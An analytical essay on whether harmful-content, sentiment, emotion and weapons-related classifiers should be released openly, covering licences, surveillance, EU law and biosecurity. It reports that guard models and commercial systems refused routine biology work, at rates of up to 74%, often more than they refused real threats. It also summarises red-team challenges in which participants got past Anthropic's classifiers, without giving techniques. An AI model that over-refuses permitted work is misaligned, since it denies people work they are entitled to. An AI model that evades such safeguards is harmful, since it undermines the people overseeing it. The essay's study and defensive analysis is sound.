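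Censors can also buy cheap classifiers in the same market. Baidu sells a version of its system that runs on the customer's own servers, and Law notes that China exports censorship technology. But sellers can refuse a customer or stop supporting the product. Open weights matter most to a censor who lacks money or a willing seller.

It is less clear whether automation has lowered the total cost of repression. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and says nobody knows whether AI has since reduced such spending significantly. This is compatible with Ryan and colleagues' finding, because Chinese platforms pay for much of the monitoring and their savings wouldn't appear in the state's security budget.

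A released classifier also adds to censorship and surveillance only what general models can't already do. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, the general model named in the Peer Review code, with CoPE, a classifier of about the same size. Going by their precision figures, Llama raised about 61 false flags for every 100 correct ones on Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, while CoPE raised about 25. On the team's own test of toxic speech, Llama raised about 203 per 100 and CoPE about 8. Llama found slightly more of the harmful posts in both tests. Precision would be lower on real traffic, and neither test involved political speech.

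How much those false flags matter to a censor depends on what happens after a person or post is flagged. If police investigate every flagged person, a more precise classifier saves them a lot of work. If software deletes flagged posts and users can't appeal, mistakes matter little to the censor, and a crude general model may be good enough. A moderator who has to answer appeals therefore often has more use for CoPE's precision than a censor does. Surveillance of individuals is the exception, because better classifiers could let a small staff watch many more people.

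### Whether a licence can forbid it

A developer who worries about censorship can publish the weights under a licence that prohibits it. OpenAI instead released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that this licence grants such broad rights that it leaves no legal room for a separate policy restricting use.

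Zentropi released CoPE under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people use, change and share a model but forbids certain uses. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that licences for policy-following classifiers should prohibit mass surveillance and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the prohibition. Licences that restrict use are fairly common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, found that 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face had them, while 61.5% had standard open-source licences.

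To enforce a restriction, the developer must first learn that someone has broken it, which is hard when a censor runs a private copy. McDuff and colleagues support these licences, but say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". They hope that hidden marks in a model's output might eventually help. This could work for generated pictures or long texts, but CoPE's one-digit answers are too short to carry a mark.

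The developer also needs a legal claim. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that licences of this kind depend on copyright, which probably doesn't protect model weights under US law. A contract might still bind people who dealt with the developer directly, but someone who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to one. At the time of their article, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction, even though people were openly using image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licences forbade.

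A developer with a valid claim still needs a court that can enforce it, and a foreign security agency is unlikely to obey a court order. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and expect licence terms to help mainly where the rule of law is respected. In those places, a prohibition could deter an employer or software company whose lawyers read the licence before approving a purchase, even if the developer would never sue.

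Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly. Public authorities can then act without relying on the developer, as San Francisco's city attorney did when suing the owners of websites that misused open image models. A law against secretly scanning staff messages would apply to an employer however it obtained the classifier, and even if it used a general language model instead, which the classifier's licence doesn't cover.

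## Whether sentiment and emotion models are a fair precedent

Developers have freely shared sentiment and emotion models for years without much public argument. A sentiment model labels text as positive, negative or sometimes neutral, and an emotion model assigns labels such as anger, joy or fear. Shops use them to sort customer reviews, and researchers use them to study novels, news and social media. An employer can also use them to look for unhappy staff, so they too are dual-use. Anyone who opposes releasing a hate speech classifier because it could be misused needs to explain why publishing an anger classifier is acceptable.

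### How widely people share them

The leading open sentiment models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads a month. One of them is *FinBERT*, which the technology investor Prosus built to read financial text. SamLowe's *roberta-base-go_emotions* has the most downloads of any emotion model in the table. The count for DistilBERT comes from *text classification*, a list by another user, jhoch.

| Model | What it labels | Downloads in a month | Month of count |
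|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | Sentiment of financial text | 5.98 million | April 2026 |
| Cardiff NLP's Twitter model | Sentiment of tweets | 3.76 million | June 2026 |
| DistilBERT SST-2 | Sentiment of English text | 3.69 million | July 2026 |
| nlptown's multilingual model | Sentiment in several languages | 961,000 | June 2026 |
| SamLowe's model | 28 labels, mostly emotions | 842,421 | August 2026 |

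These figures count requests for a model's files, and one automated system can make many requests, so they are a poor measure of how many people use the models. Using one takes very little skill. In *New Release*, Hartmann (2021) announced a free sentiment model for social media research, promising that it needed two lines of code and no expert knowledge.

Sharing has become more organised since then. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) describes a website that brings together 48 emotion datasets, half of them from Klinger's group at the University of Bamberg. The site offers models trained on each dataset and on combinations of them, and shows how well every model works on every dataset. Visitors can run some of the models in a browser, so their texts never leave their computers. Klinger intends the hub for research on texts, not for working out how individual people feel, but no software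 in the browser could distinguish the two uses.

### The argument from precedent

The case for treating these models as a precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Classifiers for harmful content are the same kind of technology as sentiment and emotion models.
2. Developers have shared sentiment and emotion models freely.
3. The results have been acceptable.
4. So developers may share classifiers for harmful content freely too.

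The download counts are enough to establish the second premise, that sentiment and emotion models are already widely shared. The first premise, that harmful-content classifiers resemble those models, is harder to establish, because the resemblance supports the conclusion only if it concerns whatever made sharing those models safe. The third premise, that the results have been acceptable, depends on who has to find them acceptable and on whether anyone would have noticed if they weren't.

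### How alike the models are

SamLowe's emotion model started as RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. SamLowe trained it further on Reddit comments that people had given one or more of 28 labels. The model returns a score from 0 to 1 for each label, and users typically apply a label when its score passes 0.5. Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's moderation classifier in nearly the same way, with eight categories of harmful content instead of emotions.

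A programmer can load Unitary's openly shared toxicity classifier, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, with the same line of code as SamLowe's model, changing only the name. Cardiff NLP's *TweetNLP* lists models for sentiment, emotion, irony, offensive language and hate speech side by side. Falcons AI's *nsfw_image_detection*, which detects sexual imagery, is a vision transformer, a similar network that takes in patches of a picture instead of words.

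The models also make similar mistakes. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, suspected that emotion models often recognise a topic instead of a feeling. Someone who writes about organising an aunt's funeral may feel proud, but a model trained mostly on sad funerals may label the text "sadness". They tested this by training classifiers repeatedly, leaving out a different topic each time. On a collection of people's accounts of emotional events, the classifiers scored 68 out of 100 on topics they had trained on and 59 on the omitted topic. Across five emotion datasets, the average scores were closer, at 66 and 62.

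Harmful-content classifiers can also mistake a subject for abuse when it appears mostly in abusive training examples. Wegge and Klinger cite earlier work on a dataset of abusive language in which football appeared almost only in abusive texts, and OpenAI's classifier learned to flag "all immigrants" for a similar reason. Sentiment models, too, can treat groups of people differently. According to the card for Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the model's score for a neutral sentence about where a film was shot changes radically with the country named.

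So the first premise is true of the architecture and the training. But the same methods would also produce a classifier for bomb-making instructions, and few people would accept the release of a film-review classifier as a reason to publish that. The premise needs to hold for the properties that affect misuse, and the models differ in at least four of these.

### Four differences that bear on release

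| | Sentiment and emotion in text | Toxicity | Adult sexual imagery | Weapons-related content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do authors try to evade the model? | Seldom, unless money is at stake | Often, to avoid removal | Often, to avoid removal | Likely, if they want to hide a plan |
| Is the target dangerous to produce? | Hardly ever | It can hurt people, but is easy to write | Mainly when it shows someone who didn't consent | Potentially deadly |
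| Can outsiders lawfully hold the training data? | Generally | Generally | Generally, with limits on privacy and consent | Some of it may be secret or controlled |
| What does an error cost? | Little in a survey, more in a staff review | A wrongly removed post or a missed threat | A wrongly removed picture or an unwanted one left up | A blocked scientist or a missed attack |

Most people who write a film review don't know or care that software will score it. Companies are an exception, because investors use software to read their reports and trade on the results. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied what happened after two finance researchers published a list of words that sound negative in financial writing. Companies whose filings had many automated readers cut back on the listed words, compared with companies whose filings had few. They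 didn't make a similar cut in words that appeared only on an older, general-purpose list of negative words.

That is a documented case in which publishing a sentiment measure helped authors evade it. The measure was a word list, which is far easier to evade than a neural network, so authors would probably take longer to adapt to FinBERT. But the case suggests that sentiment models face little evasion mainly because few authors have a reason to evade them. People who post harassment do have a reason, since a flagged post may be removed or the account closed.

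A classifier can be inverted, or used to steer a language model toward the content it detects, so the danger of that content matters. Steering by sentiment produces a gloomy paragraph at worst. Hateful text does more damage, but people don't need a classifier to produce it. Even a small improvement in the quality of instructions for a weapon could matter.

Withholding a model achieves less when its training data are public. The comments used to train SamLowe's emotion model are public, so another developer could rebuild it if it disappeared. Some datasets of toxic comments are also public, including those used to train Detoxify. When the data are hard to obtain, published weights may give outsiders a model they couldn't build themselves. This makes release more useful both to small platforms and to people who would misuse the model. The record of sentiment models can't show whether the benefit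 or the harm is larger, because almost anyone could have built a sentiment model anyway.

Errors are the least clear-cut of the four differences, because the harm they cause depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. A researcher who counts angry comments can tolerate many more wrong labels than a moderator who deletes posts. In the model card for the open toxicity classifier *toxic-comment-moderator*, lakresi tells users not to automatically remove sentences that state an LGBTQ+ identity using "is" or "are", and to send them to a human reviewer.

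An employer who uses an emotion model to judge staff is in a similar position to the moderator. At the usual threshold, SamLowe's model finds 38% of the angry comments in its test data, and about a third of its anger labels are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises that share to 60%, but then more than half the anger labels are wrong. The test data is the same kind of text that SamLowe trained the model on, and office email could easily be harder to classify.

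### The Facebook experiment

The third premise is that the results have been acceptable, but there are several well-known objections to how companies have used emotion detection. The most famous concerns Facebook, which spent a week in January 2012 altering what 689,003 users saw, to test whether emotions spread through a social network. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

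Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. For one group of users, Facebook left some of their friends' positive posts out of the News Feed, the page where users read their friends' posts. For another group, it left out some negative posts. The chance that it would omit a given emotional post ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a matching share of posts at random, so that seeing fewer posts couldn't explain the outcome.

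The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users themselves wrote:

| What Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words, per 1,000 words | Change in users' negative words, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 1 fewer | 0.4 more |
| Negative posts | 0.6 more | 0.7 fewer |

The largest standardised effect was 0.02, so the group averages differed by about one-fiftieth of the usual spread between users. No single person would notice a change this small. Kramer and colleagues argued that the effect adds up on a large network, and estimated that it would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

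The study measured users' words, not their moods, so it doesn't show whether anyone felt different. Users might have matched the tone around them. Kramer and colleagues thought copying couldn't explain everything, since users who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. A word list also misreads phrases such as "not happy", which adds noise to both the selection of posts and the result.

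Most of the public anger was about consent. Facebook didn't ask anyone to take part and relied on the general data policy that users accept when they open an account. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Facebook's experiment is weak evidence about open release. The company used commercial word-counting software and would not have needed anyone's published model. Nobody outside the company could have repeated the experiment, because influencing people required control of the feed. It does show that a very crude sentiment measure is enough for someone who already controls the feed, so withholding a better one would offer little protection.

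### Emotion monitoring at work

Open models could make it easier for employers to monitor staff, since many already hold their workers' messages. In *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI to monitor employee messages* (2024), CNBC reported on Aware, a company whose software analyses conversations on workplace services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Its analytics tool tracks sentiment and toxicity. According to Aware's chief executive, that tool can't name individual employees, but a separate one can when it finds serious threats or other behaviour the client has specified in advance.

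Aware's product uses sentiment and toxicity models for the same customer and the same purpose, so it is hard to treat only the toxicity models as risky. The toxicity score may be easier to defend, because an employer has a duty to deal with harassment but no comparable duty to know which employees are in a bad mood. Aware sells its own system, so the case doesn't show that an open release enabled anything.

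Small open models would reduce the time and hardware needed to label text. Klinger compared speeds on texts from several case studies. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose open-weight language model, labelled about 6 texts a second on four data-centre chips. The hub's own general emotion model labelled at least 1,200 a second on one consumer graphics card. At those rates, ten million staff messages would take Llama about 19 days and the small model a little over two hours.

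The large model was slightly more accurate at detecting anger, fear, joy and sadness, with an average F1 of 65%, compared with 63% for small models trained on each dataset. So if emotion models were kept private, an employer could still detect emotions with a large model, but doing so for everyone, all the time, would be considerably more expensive.

Workers have reason to worry about the models' errors as well as the surveillance. On 300 texts from new sources, which Klinger's team labelled by hand, the general model reached an F1 of only 35%. Models trained on different datasets had a median agreement of 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model labelled 69% of a set of Australian news headlines as having no emotion, while another gave that label to only 1%. An employer who chose a model by its download count could get a completely different picture of the staff than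 if they had chosen another.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and Mohammad's questions

Problems like these led Microsoft to withdraw emotion recognition from its online Face service. The feature scored photographs of people for emotions such as anger and happiness. In June 2022, Sarah Bird announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that Microsoft would retire it, together with features that guessed age and gender. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023.

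Microsoft said it withdrew its emotion recognition technology from general use because experts don't agree on what emotions are, and because the link between a facial expression and a feeling varies between situations, regions and groups of people. It also cited privacy concerns and the risk that customers would use the results to stereotype people or deny them services. Microsoft kept the technology for some controlled uses, including an app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

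Microsoft could withdraw emotion recognition from faces because it hosted the service, but it did not extend the withdrawal to text. Its catalogue of AI models still offers an open model, Hartmann's *j-hartmann-emotion-english-distilroberta-base*, that labels emotions in English text. The distinction has some logic, because people choose their words more deliberately than their facial expressions, but a sentence is also an uncertain guide to what its writer feels.

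Saif Mohammad's *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2022) lists fifty considerations for anyone who builds or uses such systems, covering task design, data, method, evaluation, and effects on privacy and social groups. Mohammad, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council who has built widely used emotion datasets, sees large potential benefits in public health and commerce, and large potential harms if the systems are used to suppress dissidents or manipulate voters.

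Mohammad wants developers to ask why they should automate a task at all, and for whose benefit, before they ask how. Much of the sheet covers assumptions developers make without noticing, such as the idea that a text reveals its author's true feelings. These questions apply to a toxicity model with few changes. Someone still has to decide whose sense of offence the labels represent, and what may happen to a person because of a score.

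Klinger cites the sheet when warning that emotion recognition can be used for surveillance or manipulation. In response, Klinger states the hub's purpose, reports results only for groups, and keeps visitors' texts in their browsers. The last measure protects users from the hub, but it doesn't protect the people whose messages a user pastes in.

### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

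The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The article that contains the ban doesn't repeat this limit, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply it there too. Under the guidelines, the ban covers a call centre's use of webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not sentiment analysis of written text. It also covers software that infers emotion from the way someone types, because typing rhythm is biometric data.

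On this reading, an employer cannot use a camera to detect who is angry but may be able to scan emails for the same thing, a distinction that may seem rather technical to employees. The guidelines don't bind the courts. European data protection law still restricts how employers handle personal messages, and the AI Act separately classes systems that monitor workers' behaviour and performance as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight.

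From 2 August 2026, the Act requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to a permitted emotion recognition system. The high-risk rules were due to apply on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these systems. The proposal did not change the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education.

The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its requirements, but not software used for a prohibited practice. *Emotion-LLaMA* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that infers emotion from faces, voices and words together, with public code and an online demonstration, and names education and counselling among the fields that could benefit. A school in the EU that ran the model on pupils' faces to see who was bored or upset would still need a medical or safety reason.

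The law therefore restricts particular uses and leaves most sharing alone. That suits the technology fairly well, because a ban on publication would have to stop a great many people from doing something easy. Cheng and colleagues' main training run took only about 20 hours on four data-centre chips. The restrictions also show that European legislators thought the free circulation of emotion models needed some correction.

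### Two ways to read the precedent

A supporter of open release can point out that openly shared sentiment models have been downloaded tens of millions of times, with very few documented cases of serious harm. The Facebook experiment, Aware's monitoring and Microsoft's face service all involved companies with their own tools. The supporter can argue that if models that reveal something as private as mood have caused so little harm, a model that recognises insults should be safe to publish too.

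A critic can use the same history to argue that developers shared emotion models with too little thought, and that the lack of controversy mostly shows that nobody was paying attention. Mohammad's sheet and the European ban both came after popular models were already in circulation. Many of the models work poorly outside their training data, and users had few ways to find this out before projects like Klinger's.

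How much the lack of documented harm is worth depends on how often harm would come to light. Let *p* be someone's initial estimate that a release has led to serious misuse, and *d* the chance that such misuse would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the estimate should fall to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that sentiment and emotion models have been misused, and who thinks misuse would come to light nine times in ten, should lower that estimate to about 9% if no misuse has been reported. If misuse would come to light only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. An employer who runs a downloaded model on staff email has no reason to announce it, and the employees may never learn why a promotion went to someone else. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence against covert monitoring, but better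 evidence against harms that are easily seen, such as a flood of generated abuse.

The precedent gives moderate support for releasing toxicity models. Their training data are often public, people can easily write toxic text without them, and employers already use the two kinds of model together. The precedent offers little evidence about evasion, which sentiment models rarely face, and the workplace cases are a reason not to release either kind carelessly. Unitary's toxicity model and others like it have also been public for years, though their record provides less evidence than the one for sentiment models. In a count from about late 2025, Cardiff NLP's hate speech model had about 1,470 downloads a month, and its main sentiment model had 3.5 million.

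For classifiers of adult sexual imagery, earlier open releases of the same kind are a closer precedent than sentiment models. Yahoo published its detector in 2016, and Falcons AI's classifier has since had more use than any model in the table of sentiment and emotion downloads. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) reported 50.8 million downloads in the 28 days to 14 February 2025. By September 2026, the page for Falcons AI's *nsfw_image_detection* on one hosting service showed 154.8 million runs. As with sentiment models, though, private misuse would go unnoticed. The precedent also doesn't extend to images of child abuse, which outsiders may not lawfully collect and whose production harms a child.

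The precedent gives almost no support for openly releasing classifiers for weapons-related content. A sentiment model detects what nearly every reader can already recognise, so nobody learns anything new from its release. A classifier for dangerous biology or chemistry may contain judgements that only a few specialists could make, and one serious misuse could outweigh the benefits of years of harmless use.

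## Weapons-related classifiers

Requests about viruses are harder to label than insults because few people can tell whether such a request is routine laboratory work. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) report in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that it took 14 specialists to write 107 tasks for testing how AI systems handle risky biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), AI companies also find it hard to tell a nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

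Some nuclear knowledge is secret as well as specialised. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Agency staff tested Anthropic's model Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then wrote a list of indicators, at a classification level they could share with Anthropic, that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, and the agency checked the results.

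The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its accuracy of 96.2% implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas few real conversations are about building nuclear weapons. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

Training data for these classifiers can be dangerous in a way that a collection of insults isn't. A classifier that screens a chatbot's answers needs examples of harmful answers, and a realistic answer about making a weapon could help someone make one.

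A missed weapons request can also do far more harm than a wrongly blocked conversation. Suppose that one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It blocks about 11,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one it catches, so it is better than no filter only if one miss is at least as bad as 11,000 wrongly blocked conversations. Many people would accept that tradeoff for a weapon that could kill thousands, but few people, if any, would accept it for insults.

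### What each part would reveal

A developer can publish some parts of a hazard classifier and withhold others, because they reveal different things:

| Part | What publication would reveal |
|---|---|
| Category definitions | Which topics the developer worries about |
| Training data | Realistic dangerous requests, and sometimes answers to them |
| Weights | How the classifier scores any text, with no limit on queries |
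| List of controlled items | Which substances or genetic sequences specialists consider dangerous, including any that few people know about |

Category definitions are usually the least sensitive part of a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the rules that Anthropic used to define harmful content about chemical weapons. The rules name broad stages, such as acquisition and production, and refer to the public lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments also publish broad definitions, such as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a public guide to the subjects that secret nuclear data cover. More precise definitions can be sensitive, and Anthropic describes the nuclear indicators without reproducing them.

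Training data can be the most sensitive part of a classifier to release. Sharma and colleagues had a model write both the requests and the answers in their training data, and that model had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone looking for help with a weapon would probably learn more from those answers than from running the finished classifier. Data that contain only requests reveal less, and a developer can leave out the technical detail.

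A weapons classifier's weights are hard to read directly, but people can use them to practise evading the classifier or to find content that it scores highly. The danger depends on how much weapons-related information the weights encode. A list of controlled items is dangerous mainly if it includes new information.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published a great deal about its Constitutional Classifiers but has not released them. These guard models screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To build them, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model used the rules to write example conversations. The team translated and reworded these to add variety, then trained Claude models on the results. One classifier reads the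 user's request, and another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

The paper includes the chemical weapons rules, a matching set of harmless topics, the mathematics of the training and practical advice for building a similar system. Anthropic has not released the weights or the training data, and the paper says it omits "certain details" to keep the system secure.

Anthropic also described the system's architecture to the people it paid to attack an early version. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. This suggests that publishing the general design does little to help attackers. But that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, and a classifier that blocks so much is harder to get past.

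In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from an improved version of the system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system withstood these attempts for five days. In the last two days, four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be universal.

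The conditions favoured the attackers. They had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and close gaps as it found them. People who downloaded the weights would also have unchanging classifiers to attack, without monitoring or a deadline. But they wouldn't have the grader, so they could learn whether a text passed but not whether an answer was correct.

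*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activations while Claude is answering. The second is a larger classifier that checks the conversations the probe passes on. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness and no universal method of defeating it.

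The probe would be of little use to outsiders, because it works only with the activations of one Claude model. The second stage is a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, so publishing it would give away a commercial language model. Anthropic therefore has a business reason as well as a security reason to withhold the weights, and its decision to do so is weak evidence that a hazard classifier built on an open model would be too dangerous to release.

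### An open first stage

The French AI safety centre CeSIA has released a classifier that sorts prompts into 11 categories of harm, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier, described in CeSIA's *Model Card for opencc-cm-escalation*, is part of OpenCC, an open project that follows Anthropic's general approach. It is a small adapter for Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and is available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

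CeSIA trained the classifier entirely on synthetic data. Claude Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, wrote scenarios for each category at four levels, from harmless to clearly harmful. CeSIA expanded each scenario into six samples of different length and sentence structure, for a total of about 30,000. It then trained the classifier on a single data-centre chip.

The classifier caught 96.1% of 1,100 harmful prompts, including 99 of the 100 about weapons. It also flagged 17% of 300 harmless prompts. CeSIA thinks this rate is probably too high for active use and attributes it to training data that were "too clean", which made the classifier react to the odd formatting and imperfect English of real prompts.

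CeSIA intends the classifier only as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to a stronger model, which decides whether to block them. OpenAI similarly runs small classifiers ahead of its reasoning model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which the first stage can tolerate many false alarms. A miss is more serious, because the prompt never reaches the stronger model.

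The false alarms still cost money, because a small platform would have to pay for a strong model to check every prompt the classifier passes on. If 1% of prompts were harmful, OpenCC's classifier would pass on about 18% of all traffic, and only about one in 19 of those prompts would be harmful. By comparison, Anthropic's probe passed on 5.5% of prompts.

The release probably adds little misuse risk. The scenarios came from a commercial model that the public can already query, and the training was cheap enough for others to repeat. The weapons result also measures only how well the classifier recognises dangerous requests, not whether it can judge if a technical answer would work. CeSIA warns that the classifier handles disguised requests poorly and relies on other parts of OpenCC to deal with them. Few people seem to have tried it so far, as the page showed two downloads in the previous month.

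### Open guard models and concealed biological threats

Some dangerous requests look harmless. In 2026 LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested six open guard models on 33 tasks with a concealed biological threat and 40 routine research tasks. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* took the tasks from the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues, which LatchBio staff had helped to write. Each threat in this benchmark is hidden in an attached file, such as a genetic sequence, and only someone who analyses the data can recognise it. Guard models can't open files, so LatchBio pasted the contents into the prompt. It ran each task three times and used the majority verdict.

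The table shows the models for which LatchBio gives both recall and the false-positive rate. The last column is recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is the multiplier from the odds formula. A multiplier of 1 is no better than picking at random.

| Guard model | Threats caught, of 33 | Routine tasks refused, of 40 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 1.4 |
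| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 0.9 |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) | 0.7 |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 8 (24%) | More than half | Less than 0.5 |

A filter that accepted everything would have been right on 40 of the 73 tasks. Gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 37 and Llama Guard 4 on 43. (LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of about 28%, which doesn't fit its other figures. They imply about 52%.)

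Llama Guard 4 often flagged threats for the wrong reason. It applied its weapons category 34 times to routine research and only three times to real threats, though these counts appear to include repeated runs. It caught threats mainly under a category for abuse of computer code, perhaps because the prompts contained scripts and sequence files. The guards also seemed to react to the names of diseases. Five of the six refused a task about controlling malaria, and four refused one about a diagnostic test for Ebola.

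Because gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, LatchBio could look for the cause of the model's errors. The reasoning usually addressed whether a task was dual-use, but in 84% of runs on concealed threats it concluded that the work was legitimate without doing the analysis that would have revealed the threat.

### How far to trust the test

Chance could have changed these numbers considerably. With 33 threats, a measured recall of 76% is compatible with a true rate of about 59% to 87%, and 24% with about 13% to 41%. LatchBio emphasizes that Shieldstral tended to give routine tasks higher danger scores than threats. Given a random threat and a random routine task, Shieldstral would score the threat higher 41% of the time. But with so few tasks, a classifier that guessed would often do that badly, so the result supports the conclusion that Shieldstral did no better than chance, but not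 that it systematically ranks threats below routine tasks.

LatchBio's customers lose time when a guard blocks routine biology, so the company has an interest in showing that guards refuse too much. The benchmark's definition of a routine task makes that easier to show. Wintermute and colleagues adapted the routine tasks from published research, but they write that these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that an ideal system should never refuse, so a cautious developer could defend some of the refusals.

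The test also gave the models a task their developers hadn't prepared them for, since most guard models learn to recognise harmful language rather than long genetic sequences. LatchBio accepts that its tasks lie outside some models' training, and notes that only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its categories. It argues that guard models should still face such a test because biological weapons are one of the main threats AI companies worry about.

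Shieldstral's model card, in a copy hosted by FriendliAI, reports only general safety tests and warns that very long documents can make the model less reliable. On ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot requests, Shieldstral had an F1 of 84.1%, compared with 51.0% for Llama Guard 4. But Llama Guard 4 did best on LatchBio's tasks, so a model's score on general harms poorly predicts how it handles concealed biological ones.

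Gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better with a fuller policy. LatchBio's was about 55 words long and had no definitions or examples, while OpenAI recommends several hundred words with both. But a longer policy wouldn't have enabled the model to analyse a sequence.

Closed systems had similar trouble. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of commercial models and the software that runs them. These refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of concealed threats, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than concealed threats. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could reason about it. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 leading models on biology prompts, calls it an open question whether such filters prevent much harm.

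### What weak classifiers imply for release

LatchBio's results suggest that the open models add little misuse risk in biology. Someone who sorted a generator's output with Llama Guard 4 would improve the odds of finding a concealed threat from 1 in 99 to about 1.4 in 99, and the other three models in the table would make the search worse. But a classifier that can't separate threats from routine work also can't protect a laboratory or a chatbot from them. A developer therefore can't claim both that release is safe because the classifier fails to recognise threats and that release helps defend against skilled attackers.

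When a threat is easy to recognise, a classifier can help platforms without giving much help to people searching for harmful content. OpenCC's classifier caught 99% of the weapons prompts in CeSIA's test and flagged 17% of harmless prompts, so a flag would multiply the odds that a prompt is weapons-related by about six. This would help a platform stop unskilled people who ask plainly for help with a weapon. It would be almost useless to someone searching for harmful content, who can recognise a plain request without software. The case for open release in this field is therefore strongest for a classifier that automates a judgement most readers could make themselves.

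A classifier that could analyse biological data like an expert would be much more valuable to both defenders and attackers. Wintermute and colleagues found a hint that such classifiers are possible. When they asked models to judge a task instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of concealed threats, compared with 13% when asked to carry it out. The sample was small because filters blocked many requests. If later classifiers do much better, the evidence that today's open models are harmless won't apply to them.

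### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order already check for hazards voluntarily, using software that compares each ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous viruses, other microbes and toxins. No country legally required these checks when Wheeler (2024) wrote *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for the US to require them.

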